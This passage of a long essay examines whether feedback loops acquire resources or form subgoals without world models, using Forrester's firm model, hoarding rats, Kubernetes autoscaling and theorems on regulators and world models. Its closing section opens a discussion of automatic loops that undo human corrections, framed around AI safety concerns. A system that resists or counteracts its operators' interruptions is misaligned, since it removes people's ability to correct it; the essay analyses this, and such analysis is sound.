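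Blom then asked what reference signal a jumper could be following when clearing a greater height than ever before, and rejected an imagined one because nobody could test for it. This is a good objection to the idea that every target is a recording of a past perception, though the 1960 article does allow combinations of recordings to form new targets. It is a weaker objection to the idea of layered targets, because the upper loop in the heating system can set the water target to 70 degrees on the first very cold day, with no record of water that hot.

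Blom's remarks about knowledge are more relevant to subgoals. A child burned once by a hot stove stays away from it, and someone who has read about Chernobyl in the newspaper stays away from Chernobyl. The burn is an error that could set off reorganization, though random changes would seldom produce the right habit after a single burn. The newspaper reader has never been to Chernobyl or been harmed by it, so there is no error to set off reorganization. The reader could use the imagination connection to picture a visit and perceive the danger in advance, but only after learning from the newspaper that the place is dangerous.

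## 1968 to 2026: feedback loops that acquire capacity

The firm that Jay Forrester modeled in 1968 can expand its factory even though nobody there forecasts sales. A firm that forecasts its sales can build before it runs short of capacity. Forrester, an engineer at MIT, had founded system dynamics, a field that simulates organizations as networks of feedback loops. He based the model on a case study of an electronics manufacturer and followed its senior managers' account of how they handled growth. Morecroft (1981), in *System Dynamics*, rebuilt the model and examined what information each decision in it uses.

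### Ordering capacity when deliveries run late

The firm's delivery delay is its backlog divided by the number of orders it fills each month. With 4,000 orders waiting and 1,000 filled a month, a customer waits four months. A feedback loop compares a smoothed version of this delay with a target. When the delay is above the target, the firm orders more production capacity, in proportion to what it already has. In Morecroft's version, it orders an extra 2 percent a month when the delay is one and a half times the target, and 7 percent when it is twice the target. Forrester chose this signal because he considered the backlog and the customer's wait among the most persuasive signs of whether capacity is adequate (quoted in Membrillo, Ritchie-Dunham and Garcia Madrid, *Applying System-Wide Discovery Analysis to the Market Growth model*, 1999).

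Morecroft first tested this loop by itself. The simulated firm begins with 1,000 orders a month, a capacity of 2,000 units a month and a delivery target of two months. In month 10, orders jump to 1,500. The backlog grows, the factory uses more of its capacity, deliveries slow down and the firm starts ordering capacity. By month 24 the firm fills orders as fast as they arrive, and the delivery delay and the factory's workload then drift back toward their starting values. The factory began at half its capacity, so to return fully to that level it would need a capacity of 3,000 units a month. Nobody entered 3,000 into the model, and Morecroft points out that none of the equations computes how much capacity the demand requires.

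Extra capacity is an instrumental subgoal here, because the firm acquires it to shorten the wait. The managers of the real firm surely knew that more machines mean faster deliveries, but the equations contain only a rule to order more capacity when deliveries are late. If a shortage of an imported part were causing the delay, new machines would stand idle. The rule would still order 7 percent more capacity every month if delivery times were stuck at twice a fixed target.

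The sales force grows in a different way. Hiring is ordinary negative feedback, which over about 20 months closes the gap between the number of salespeople and the number the marketing budget can pay for. But the budget is a fixed share of revenue, and salespeople bring in revenue. Suppose the orders from each salesperson pay for 1.2 salespeople. Ten of them then justify twelve, and twelve justify 14.4, so the gap never closes and the sales force grows by about 1 percent a month. When Morecroft simulated this part of the firm with unlimited production, sales grew exponentially for the whole 80 months of the run. So a loop that only closes a gap can accumulate without limit if closing the gap raises the target. (Engineers would describe the larger circle, from salespeople through revenue and back to salespeople, as positive feedback.)

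### When the delivery target drifts

Morecroft found that with both parts working together, the firm could shrink even though the model's market has no limit. For this simulation, he replaced the fixed delivery target with an average of the firm's own past delays. He also made the managers reluctant to invest by subtracting 0.3 from the ratio of delay to target before applying the ordering rule. The reluctance came from Forrester's case. As Morecroft (1983) explains in *Rationality and Structure in Behavioral Models of Business Systems*, the firm's president insisted on approving all capital spending personally, and large backlogs had to build up before an expansion seemed justified.

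A simplified calculation shows the effect of these changes. Suppose customers wait four months throughout, while the target starts at two months and moves toward the actual delay with Morecroft's averaging time of a year. The ratio begins at 2, so the firm orders 4 percent more capacity a month, compared with 7 percent if its managers were not reluctant. After a little over nine months, the target has risen to 3.08 months and the ratio has fallen to 1.3. The firm then stops ordering and soon begins cutting capacity, although its customers still wait four months.

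In the full simulation, the delay varies and also affects sales. The firm's capacity and sales force grow for 18 months, then growth falters and both eventually decline. Because this run combined a drifting target with reluctant managers, it doesn't show how much damage the drift would do alone. The Systems Thinker's *Using “Growth and Underinvestment” for Capital Planning* describes the drift as a self-reinforcing trap in which lower standards reduce investment, which lowers standards further.

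The same article points out that when a firm waits too long to invest, poor service drives customers away, and the signal to expand may seldom come. This matters for any claim that feedback loops tend to gather resources, because the gap between the delay and its target can shrink when the firm builds a bigger factory, when customers give up or when the target rises. The loop responds to the smaller gap in the same way whatever the cause. In the case of the imported part, a rising target would even be useful, since it would end the orders for idle machines, though the orders would stop because the gap had closed and not because the machines were idle.

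Salespeople in the model can also damage the goal they are meant to serve. In Membrillo and colleagues' map of the firm's goals, the sales department books as many orders as possible to increase sales. This works at first, but it lengthens the delivery delay, which reduces sales in the long run. The salespeople continue because their department measures orders booked, while delays appear in the production department's figures.

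### Organizations with a fixed repertoire

Morecroft explains this narrowness with the economist Herbert Simon's principle that people's capacity to solve complex problems is very small compared with the size of those problems. Organizations cope by dividing decisions among departments, each with its own target, a little local information and a rule of thumb.

The political scientist John Steinbruner had developed a similar view into a general theory in his 1974 book *The Cybernetic Theory of Decision*, which drew on Ashby's work. In Steinbruner's account, officials often watch a few variables instead of comparing options by their estimated results. When one of these variables leaves its acceptable range, they respond with a procedure from an established repertoire. If the procedures keep failing, the organization may change them without anyone working out why they failed, much as the homeostat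 changed its switch settings.

A passport office that monitors how long applicants wait might have procedures for responding to long waits: authorize overtime, hire temporary staff, and finally ask the ministry for a larger budget. A steady rise in applications would make the office's budget grow year after year, and an outsider might conclude that the office wanted to expand. Without the budget request in its procedures, the same rise would lead only to overtime, temporary hires, and a longer queue.

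Organizations are hard to interpret as evidence because they consist of people. The clerk who files the budget request may do so because the manual requires it, yet also be able to explain that more staff would shorten the queue. Like the overtrained mice that kept pressing a lever, the office may contain the information that a means serves a goal while something else controls what it does. Steinbruner did not think that fixed procedures were enough to explain government policy. In his main case, a 1960s plan for a NATO nuclear force with crews of mixed nationality, he added a theory of how officials form beliefs and hold on to them.

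### Rats that hoard when they are thin

Animals that store food acquire resources without manuals or ministries. In 1980 Marc Fantino and Michel Cabanac reported that a rat given the chance to carry food home does so in proportion to the weight it has lost. Gosselin and Cabanac (1998), in *Hoarding Behavior in Obese and Control Rats*, write the relationship as

y = ax + b,

where y is the amount of food hoarded, x is the rat's weight and a is negative. Take a = −2 and b = 800, with everything in grams. These values are made up, but they make the rule easy to follow. A rat that weighs 400 grams hoards nothing, one that has shrunk to 380 hoards 40 grams, and one that has shrunk to 350 hoards 100. The same equation can be written y = 2(400 − x), which is the rule for the heater in the cold room with a setpoint of 400 and a gain of 2.

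Researchers can therefore estimate the weight a rat's body defends from the weight at which the rat begins hoarding. *Influence of pellet size on rat's hoarding behavior* (Cabanac and Charron, 2003) describes this use of the threshold as routine. Hoarding may depend on body fat rather than total weight. In *Ponderostat*, Cabanac and Gosselin (1996) measured the body fat of only three rats after hoarding sessions and found that the rats hoarded more when they had less fat.

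*Rats eating and hoarding as a function of body weight and cost* reports experiments in which rats had access to food in two-hour sessions, which were spaced further apart to make them lose weight. The rats ate the same amount in each session however thin they were, but they carried more food home as they lost weight, so hoarding isn't just a side effect of a bigger appetite. They carried less when the food was farther away. Rats may weigh the benefit of food against the effort of fetching it, or they may simply have had time for fewer trips when each one took longer.

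Hoarding can make a large difference to an animal's survival. In *Food hoarding behaviour in the golden hamster (Mesocricetus auratus)*, Phillips, Robinson and Davey gave hamsters limited access to food. The hamsters did not eat more at each meal but took more food to their hoards. Those that could keep their hoards stayed about as heavy as hamsters with unlimited food, while those that could not rapidly lost weight.

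Natural selection presumably made low weight trigger hoarding because, in the wild, a hoard feeds the animal later. An experimenter can cut the link between hoarding and later feeding by taking the hoard away. Something like this must have happened to the rats, since they could hardly have kept losing weight if they had been free between sessions to eat everything they had carried home. They kept hoarding, and did so more as they got thinner. A rat whose hoarding depended on the information that the food would be there the next day might have stopped after repeatedly finding it gone. The result fits better with hoarding as a built-in means, but this was not a proper link-cutting test, because the rats were also getting hungrier and had nothing else to try.

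### Renting computers by feedback

The clearest modern case of a loop that acquires resources is in software. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs on groups of computers. When many people use a website at once, Kubernetes can run more copies of the program behind it. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the official documentation, a controller checks the average load on the copies every 15 seconds by default and applies the rule

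new copies = current copies × measured load / target load,

rounded up to a whole number. It makes no change if the measured load is within 10 percent of the target. With four copies at 90 percent load and a target of 60 percent, the rule gives 4 × 90/60 = 6. If the same work then spreads over six copies, each runs at 60 percent.

This rule computes how much capacity is needed, whereas Forrester's firm only pushes its capacity in the right direction. Four copies at 90 percent are doing 360 percentage points of work, and 360 divided by 60 is 6. The division amounts to a tiny world model, supplied by a programmer, in which the total work is fixed and the copies share it equally. The controller then reads the load again and applies the same formula, without ever comparing the new load with the 60 percent it predicted.

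The new number of copies then becomes the setpoint of another controller, which starts or stops copies until the actual number matches. In many installations, a further loop rents another machine from a cloud provider whenever no existing machine has room for a copy. If each machine has room for four copies, going from four copies to six makes this loop rent a second machine. The loops work the same way whether the copies are web servers or AI agents.

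Kubernetes also removes capacity less readily than it adds it. When reducing the number of copies, the controller goes no lower than the highest number it computed in the past five minutes. When it tracks several measures of load, it computes a number of copies for each and uses the highest. If it can't read one of these measures, it may still add copies, but it will not remove any. According to the documentation, the five-minute rule smooths out rapid fluctuations in the measurements. The other rules presumably exist because too few copies would inconvenience users, while too many only cost money. Someone who watched only the number of copies might still suspect that the system wanted computing power.

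### When more copies don't help

The formula works when extra copies relieve the load. Suppose the bottleneck is an overloaded database, and every copy stays busy resending it the same failed requests. Each copy then stays at 90 percent load however many there are. The controller multiplies the number of copies by one and a half each time and rounds up, so four copies become 6, 9, 14 and 21. If the operator has set a maximum of 30, the number stops there, with eight machines rented to run copies that may be slowing the database.

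This growth is less sudden than the 15-second cycle suggests, because the controller counts copies that are still starting up as having no load. When six copies are at 90 percent and three more are starting, the average is 540/9 = 60 percent and the controller waits. Once the new copies are running and are as busy as the old ones, it adds five more, although a human operator would take the same evidence as a reason to look elsewhere for the problem.

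Starting a copy can also create load. According to the documentation, some programs, such as those written in Java, use the processor heavily while they warm up. Suppose Kubernetes had no protection against this, and two new copies were running at 100 percent while four old ones were still at 90. The average would be 93 percent, and the rule would raise the number of copies to ten. Six copies would then be warming up, which would bring the average to 96 percent, and the rule would raise the number to sixteen. The controller would be responding to a shortage that its own additions had caused, much as the sales force in Forrester's model grew to fill a budget that it was enlarging. By default, Kubernetes ignores the processor use of a new copy for its first five minutes unless the copy has reported that it is ready. The protection therefore depends on people setting the waiting period correctly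 and on programs not reporting too soon that they are ready.

Unlike the integral controller in the cold room, the autoscaler doesn't accumulate error while it is at its maximum. It recalculates the required number of copies from the current number and load, so at 30 copies and 90 percent load the result is always 45. If somebody repairs the database, there is no accumulated error to work off, and the autoscaler removes the extra copies after about five minutes.

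The autoscaler cannot raise its own maximum either. It will stay at 30 copies for a year if the database stays broken that long. An engineer could write a script that raises the maximum by ten whenever the number of copies has been at the maximum for an hour. The autoscaler and script together would then pursue a higher maximum until they reached the cloud provider's spending limit, and raising that limit would require another script.

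### Acquiring before the shortage

All of these loops start acquiring capacity only after something has gone wrong, which is a problem when capacity takes a long time to arrive. If demand grows by 5 percent a month and a new production line takes six months to build, a firm that orders enough capacity for today's demand will receive it when demand is 34 percent higher.

Delays can also leave a firm with more capacity than it needs. The documentation for the simulation program Vensim includes a small model of a firm that adjusts its capacity in response to its backlog. After a sudden rise in orders, the backlog grows for a year, capacity overshoots, and the firm has an excess by the fourth year. Nothing in the model represents this surplus as a reserve, though it would serve as one if orders rose again.

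A loop can hold a reserve by design if its setpoint includes one. The autoscaler's target of 60 percent leaves two-fifths of each copy's capacity idle, so the website can absorb two-thirds more work before the copies are full. An operator can enlarge the reserve by lowering the target to 40 percent, and the controller will then keep nine copies where it used to keep six. The controller holds this spare capacity before any surge without needing to represent surges, because the operator accounted for them when setting the target.

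A similar change can make Forrester's firm acquire capacity early. O'Reilly's *Redesign of the Investment Policy*, part of a textbook chapter on the model, considers having the firm forecast its orders and build to match, but finds it more interesting to make the top managers optimistic. This only requires reversing the sign of their bias, so that the ordering rule adds 0.3 to the ratio of delay to target instead of subtracting it. With Morecroft's figures, a firm whose deliveries were exactly on target would order about 1.2 percent more capacity every month. If the target were fixed at two months, the firm would keep expanding until deliveries took 1.4 months, or indefinitely if its factory could never deliver that fast. In the equations, this optimism is just a stricter delivery target, although it looks like foresight.

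Even a system that forecasts its needs doesn't have to represent its subgoal. Suppose the autoscaler predicts from past traffic that the load will double at nine every morning, and starts extra copies at ten to nine. If the database is the bottleneck, the extra copies won't help, but the autoscaler will start them anyway. It forecasts only the load, and the link between load and copies still comes from the programmer's formula. Similarly, a squirrel that buries nuts in autumn may be responding only to the season. Acquiring resources early is therefore not, on its own, good evidence that a system has inferred why they will be useful.

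People do sometimes make that inference. O'Reilly's *Policy Structure and Formulations for Capital Investment*, from the same chapter, notes that some business leaders invest according to a vision of future demand, while others want hard evidence that the factory's capacity is strained. A leader of the first kind can decide to build a factory for a product that has no customers yet, and so no backlog or late deliveries for a loop to correct.

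### Six copies as a subgoal

Those who think these loops generate subgoals can cite the six copies. Like the heating system's water target, the number six isn't in the operator's settings, and it falls back to four if the operator raises the target load from 60 to 90 percent. Another controller maintains the number by replacing any copy that stops. It would be odd to deny that this is an instrumental subgoal just because the controller can't explain it. Many people save a tenth of their salary because their parents did, and they save as much as they would if they could explain the amount.

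This argument is right that the loop sets target numbers of copies that nobody chose, and the bill for the machines is the same whatever one calls those targets. But somebody decided in advance that the loop would vary the number of copies. At the maximum of 30, with the database still overloaded, a human operator might repair the database, store the answers to common requests, turn some users away or ask for more money. The autoscaler does none of these, and it kept adding copies long after they had stopped helping.

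A defender could reply that, as with the typist's keystrokes, this depends on the level of description, since six copies and nine copies could count as two means or as one. Counting the links a system relies on, instead of the states it reaches, makes the choice less arbitrary. Six, nine and thirty copies all help because copies share the work, and a programmer supplied that link. Repairing the database would help for a different reason, so a system that came to do it would have gained a link. By this count, the autoscaler gains no links however many machines it rents, and neither do the equations of Forrester's model. The manufacturer that Forrester studied could have gained one, because a manager who saw rows of idle machines could have asked what was really holding up the orders.

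## 1970 to 2026: whether a regulator must contain a model

A manager who noticed idle machines would have been using a model of the factory, meaning information about how extra machines affect delivery times. Forrester's ordering rule had no such model. In 1970 Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant published a theorem that seems to imply that any rule that regulates well must contain a model, but it proves much less. If every good regulator did need a model, no successful feedback loop could produce a subgoal without a model of some kind. Some later theorems come closer to proving that regulators need models.

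### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a regulator that responds to a system's state, where the state and the response together determine an outcome. They call the regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose that without heating a room is 20 degrees on mild days and 16 on cold days, and that either of two identical heaters, A and B, can warm it by four degrees. One regulator turns on A every cold day. Another tosses a coin each cold day to choose between A and B. Both are good, because both keep the room at 20 every day.

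The proof considers a regulator that sometimes gives different responses to the same state, leading to different outcomes. Its outcomes would be more predictable if it always gave the response that led to the outcome that was already more common. So the best regulators vary their response to a state only when the responses have the same effect, as A and B do. Dropping the spare responses leaves a regulator with exactly one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model of the system because its responses correspond to the system's states, with "off" for mild days and "A" for cold ones.

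The coin-tossing regulator works equally well, but its responses don't correspond to the weather in this way. As Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, the theorem covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", despite the word "every" in the 1970 paper's title. The 1970 abstract more carefully limits the result to regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple". But it also states as a corollary that a living brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival.

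Even for the simplest regulators, the theorem uses "model" in a very weak sense. If the walls are so thick that the room stays at 20 in all weather, the best regulator always leaves the heaters off, and this single response counts as a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *General agents contain world models* and conclude that a fixed response to each state is not meaningful evidence of a model. Like the law of requisite variety, the theorem also assumes that the regulator has information about the weather before it responds, but a thermostat has no such information.

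In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth, 2023) proposes a repair in which the regulator must compress its observations into a limited memory before it receives its goal. If the possible goals are varied enough, the smallest memory that serves them all must contain everything the observations reveal about how likely each state of the system is. A heater with a permanent setpoint of 20 has only one goal, so it can discard any information irrelevant to that goal.

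### Integral action as a model of constant weather

In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a theorem in control engineering, the internal model principle, for linear systems. Roughly, a controller that removes the error completely, even when the equipment differs slightly from its specification, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances.

Integral action is the simplest case. In the first example, it held the room at exactly 20 degrees by settling at 25 degrees of heating when d was −5 and at 15 when d was 5. The controller's only input, the error, was zero both times, so something inside the controller must have stayed at 25 the first time and at 15 the second.

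The accumulated output of an integral controller does this, because it stops changing when the error is zero. Constant weather follows the same rule, since its rate of change is also zero. In this sense the controller contains a model of constant weather. Someone who knew the setpoint and read the heater's output, u, could calculate the weather as 20 − u.

Other kinds of weather require other models. Suppose the outdoor temperature falls by half a degree every hour. The heating must then rise by half a degree an hour. The rule from the first example raises the heating by one degree an hour for each degree of error, so it keeps up only once the room has settled at 19.5, half a degree too cold. A second integrator can remove this error, because it can store a constant rate of change. For weather that warms and cools on a daily cycle, the controller needs a part that oscillates once a day.

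Without the condition about imperfect equipment, a controller would need only an outdoor thermometer and the rule u = 20 − d. But if the heater delivered 90 percent of the demanded warming, this controller would leave the room at 17.5 degrees when d was −5. Integral action would raise the demand to about 27.8 degrees and bring the room back to 20.

The principle also applies only to controllers that remove the error completely. The original heater has no integrator, but with a gain of 99 instead of 9, it would reduce the effect of any change in the weather on the room's temperature to a hundredth of what it would be without the heater, if the room responded quickly enough for such a high gain to be stable. For most purposes, that would be excellent regulation without any model of the weather.

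In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) examine the assumptions behind a more abstract version of the principle. One is that once the controller has reached its target, its state changes independently of what happens in the room. An integrator meets this condition when the error is exactly zero, but a controller that has to cope with noise violates it because it keeps reacting. Another is that each state of the environment eventually corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system, made up of environment, room and controller. They find this assumption hard to justify. Without it, they can still prove that the controller models the whole system, including itself, but not that it models the environment alone.

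They also quote Wonham's description of the environment as a "convenient fiction" that a designer uses to specify the disturbances the controller has to handle. An integrator would hold the room at 20 just as well if the steady chill came from an open freezer. Its model contains nothing about where a disturbance comes from or what else might remove it.

### How bacteria adapt to a background

Bacteria have integral action too. To detect a rise in food concentration against any background, *E. coli* has to adapt to that background. After a sudden increase in an attractive chemical, it tumbles less for a while and then returns almost exactly to its earlier tumbling rate, although the chemical is still there.

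Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues showed in 2000 that integral feedback could explain this. They analyzed an existing model of the cell's receptors, which make the cell tumble when they are active. The attractive chemical makes receptors less active, while small chemical tags called methyl groups make them more active. In the model, one enzyme adds tags at a steady rate, and another removes them only from active receptors.

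Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a cell adds two tags a second and removes them at four a second times the active fraction of its receptors. The two rates balance only when half the receptors are active. If food reduces the active fraction to a quarter, the cell removes only one tag a second, so tags build up until half the receptors are active again. The number of tags is the accumulated error. The setpoint of one half is the ratio of two to four, and nothing in the cell stores it separately. Changing the amount of the enzyme that adds tags, or of the one that removes them, moves the setpoint, but the cell still returns exactly to the new one. Yi and colleagues used the internal model principle to argue that any mechanism that returns this exactly despite such variation must contain integral feedback.

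The number of tags rises with the background level of food, so it carries information about the cell's surroundings. In episode 15 of AXRP (2022), a podcast about AI safety research, Wentworth remarks that biologists always describe *E. coli* as collecting information to keep an internal model of the world, but that the models they write down are simple dynamical systems. Both descriptions can be true if "internal model" means only that the number of tags tracks the food level.

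But the tags carry no information about nutrition. The biochemist Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims toward some chemicals it can hardly metabolize. This amounts to a link-cutting test, and the bacteria fail it much as the beavers did when they piled mud on a loudspeaker.

### Robots and governors

Other researchers argued that even quite complex behavior requires no model. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described robots built from layers that each connect sensors to motors. One layer avoids obstacles, another makes the robot wander, and a third sends it toward distant places. Brooks proposed that such a robot use the world as its own model, sensing it again whenever it needs information.

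Brooks's laboratory at MIT also built Herbert, a robot that collected empty soda cans. When Herbert stopped in front of a can, the arm's controller detected that the wheels had stopped turning and the arm reached out, without any message from the wheels. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Stopping was a means to reaching, and reaching was a means to gripping, but Herbert's builders had supplied both links, and the robot stored neither. Holding the wheels still might have triggered the arm even with no can nearby.

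The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a similar case in 1995 with the steam-engine governor, the example Nagel had used in 1977. A computer could control the engine by measuring its speed, comparing it with a target, calculating a new position for the steam valve, moving the valve and starting again. The governor has no such steps, because a linkage moves the valve as the weights swing. Van Gelder denied that the angle of the weights' arms represents the speed. The angle matches the speed only when the engine runs steadily, because the arms lag behind when the speed changes. The angle and the speed also continually affect each other, and van Gelder thought this relationship too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another.

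In a 1998 reply, the philosopher William Bechtel argued that the Watt governor's arms represent the flywheel's speed. The valve can't respond to the flywheel directly, so an engineer added arms to convey the speed in a form the valve could use. Bechtel has the better argument about the arms. A thermometer also lags behind the temperature, and in a thermostat its reading affects the temperature it measures, but it would be odd to deny that the reading represents the temperature.

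This makes little difference to the question about subgoals. The governor's arms carry information about the speed, but nothing in the governor carries the information that closing the valve slows the engine. If a mechanic reversed the linkage, the engine would run faster and faster. The governor also doesn't model its load in the sense that an integral controller does. Under a heavier load the valve must stay further open, which requires the weights to hang lower and the engine to run slightly slower, so some error remains.

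More generally, an internal structure may resemble the environment without representing it. In *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*, Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, if a robot's internal state always predicts its sensor readings, its internal states must match the environment's structure as far as the sensors can reveal it. Enactivists in cognitive science, who explain minds by how they engage with the world, hold that such a match doesn't amount to representation. Weinstein and colleagues take this view seriously, and note that the match can arise even when producing it is not the system's goal.

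### The thermostat's beliefs

Virgo and colleagues accept that many good regulators have no obvious model, but they defend the claim that every good regulator has one by letting an observer attribute it. The observer first chooses which combined states of regulator and environment are acceptable. The regulator is good if there is a group of acceptable states that the combined system never leaves once inside. The observer can then say that the regulator, when in a given state, "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that accompany that state in the group.

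For example, suppose a room warms by a degree an hour when the heating is on and cools by a degree an hour when it is off. A thermostat turns the heating on when it reads 19 degrees or less and off when it reads 21 or more. At 20 it leaves the switch as it is. Starting at 19, the room warms through 20 to 21, where the heating turns off, then cools through 20 to 19, where it turns on again. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as a belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as a belief that it is at 20 or 21.

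Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs attributed in this way always change consistently. Someone who believed that the room was at 19 or 20 would expect it to be at 20 or 21 after an hour of heating. If the thermometer then read 21, they would conclude that the room was at 21. The thermostat turns the heating off, so the belief attributed to it becomes "20 or 21", which is vaguer but still true. The theorem allows a regulator to lose information like this.

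This reasoning uses the fact that heating warms the room. The observer supplied that fact, so the thermostat only seems to have information about the link between means and goal. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the switch would still turn on at 19, and the attributed model would be wrong even though nothing in the thermostat had changed. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer chooses where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and how to interpret its way of doing it, and that another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same system.

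Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop as an extreme case. It has only one state, so the belief attributed to it, roughly that the door is in a condition in which it will stay open, never changes. Their theorem permits this interpretation, but they don't recommend taking it seriously. The opposite extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose attributed beliefs change with the evidence. Many real systems fall in between. Conant and Ashby had concluded that anyone designing a regulator should begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject this because a good regulator's model can be as trivial as the doorstop's.

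### Competence at many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind begin with what a system can achieve. Their environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the agent can see which state it is in. In each state it chooses among at least two actions, and the probability of each result is fixed. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

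The agent receives a goal and acts. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is called the failure rate. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or learned, apart from always choosing the same action in the same circumstances. It states that an outsider who sees only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can estimate the probability P of any result of any action, with an error of at most

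√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof gives the agent something like a series of bets. Suppose a boiler has an unreliable igniter. The outsider gives the agent this goal: either press the green button and then have the igniter succeed at most 20 times in 50 tries, or press the red button and then have it succeed more than 20 times. The agent can't influence the igniter, so its best choice is the button paired with the likelier result. The outsider then repeats the question with 21 in place of 20, then 22, and so on. If the igniter works half the time, a perfect agent switches from red to green at 25, and 25/50 gives the correct probability of 0.5. If the igniter works 30 percent of the time, the agent switches at 15.

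Fifty tries correspond to a depth of 101, because each try counts as two subgoals and pressing the button is one more. With P = 0.5 and no failures, the formula bounds the error at √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. With a failure rate of one half, the bound is √(0.5/50), or 0.1. This bound is loose. In the igniter example, an agent with a failure rate of one half may press either button as long as that button's result is at least half as likely as the other's. It must still switch to green between 23 and 27, so the estimate is off by at most 0.04.

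Longer goals compensate for frequent failure. Even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, goals of depth 1,001 bring the error bound back to about 0.07. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If an action causes an accident once in a thousand times, the error bound at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the accident's probability. An agent can therefore be competent at all these goals and still have little information about rare accidents.

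Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can recover a model from behavior alone. But these agents had learned explicit models and planned with them, so it doesn't test whether agents designed without a model acquire one.

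Another theorem in the same paper concerns agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Suppose an agent must choose the switch that is more likely to warm the room in the next minute, and both switches are equally reliable. Either choice is then optimal, whether the switches work 1 percent of the time or 99 percent. An observer can't infer these probabilities from the agent's choices, so an agent can pursue such goals optimally even if no model can be recovered from its choices.

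### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

Real agents often choose at random and rarely see the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, provided the failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the red and green buttons always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet an outsider can learn nothing about the igniter from its choices. An agent with a failure rate below one half must favor the more likely result whenever the difference is large enough, so the outsider can still estimate the probability, though less accurately.

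| Failure rate | Largest error, Richens and colleagues | Largest error, Cifuentes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | No bound |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | No bound |

These figures are for P = 0.5 and a depth of 101.

Strangely, the extension applies even to an agent that can't tell any two states apart, as Cifuentes openly discusses. After pressing a button, this agent can do no better than move at random until it has happened to try the igniter 50 times. It only has to get the first choice right, and that choice depends on the igniter's probability. The outsider also judges success by the true state of the world, so the agent can reach a goal without being able to detect it. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, it could be perfect without any recoverable model of the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent also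 had to be quick.

This makes the 2026 theorem weaker support than its title suggests for the claim that capable agents in the real world must have world models. The original theorem is more convincing, but only for environments that the agent can observe fully.

### Disturbances, means and subgoals

An integral controller's model of its disturbances can't serve as a model of its means. In the layered heating system, the upper loop raised the water target from 60 to 80 degrees when someone partly closed the radiator valve. It would have done the same if the valve had stayed open and d had fallen from −4 to −12. The target of 80 shows how hot the water has to be, but not whether the weather got worse or the radiators got weaker. If the valve is fully closed, the loop keeps raising the water target, just as it would in weather too cold for any amount of hot water to offset. To stop, it would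 need information about the valve or the radiators, which the internal model principle doesn't require it to have.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't apply to the heating system either. A loop with one fixed setpoint has a single goal, and no outsider can give it the choice between the red and green buttons. The lower loop accepts many targets, but each is just a temperature to reach. The theorem doesn't apply to the autoscaler that rents computers, for the same reasons. An engineer could build a model into any of these loops, but the theorem gives no reason to expect one, however well they regulate.

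If a system meets the theorem's conditions, the model an outsider can recover from it includes links between means and goals, such as the probability that firing the boiler leads to a warm room. So a system can't be competent at a wide enough range of long goals in a fully visible environment without carrying information about which actions lead to which outcomes, even if its designers built it entirely from feedback loops. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to extend Brooks's approach to general competence without models of any kind.

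An agent can carry this information without using it to choose means, as the overtrained mice showed. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists, not that the agent plans with it. A table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, because an outsider could recover the probabilities from it. If a plumber rerouted the boiler's pipe to the garden, the table would still list "fire the boiler" under "warm the room". The theorem assumes that the probabilities never change, so it doesn't cover link-cutting tests.

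A 2024 theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt comes closer to covering them. It states that an agent that adapts to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a model of what causes what. Richens and colleagues explain that adapting to such changes requires strictly more information than handling many goals in an unchanging environment. If two gauges on the boiler always move together, an agent can be perfect at every goal without information about which one drives the other, as long as no one disconnects them.

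None of these theorems rules out a controller finding the means to its goal by trial and error. The switch-flipping controller can come to keep a reserve boiler hot without any model, if it has time to search. But it would have to search again for each new goal, and until it finished, it would not be competent in the sense that Richens and colleagues require. Their theorem therefore limits only what blind search can achieve at the first attempt.

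## 1994 to 2026: feedback loops that resist interruption

A running loop can counteract a person's interference immediately, without a model of that person, whereas searching for new means takes time. Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that act too fast for people to interfere effectively. Since then, some airline crews have had time to interfere with automatic loops, but the loops undid their corrections or left the aircraft almost impossible to control. How a loop responds depends mostly on where the person interferes.

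### Four ways to interrupt a heater

The heater with integral action holds a room at 20 degrees. When the room would otherwise be at 5 degrees, the heater supplies 15 degrees of heating. A visitor who finds the room too warm could interfere in several ways.

| Kind of interruption | What the visitor does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
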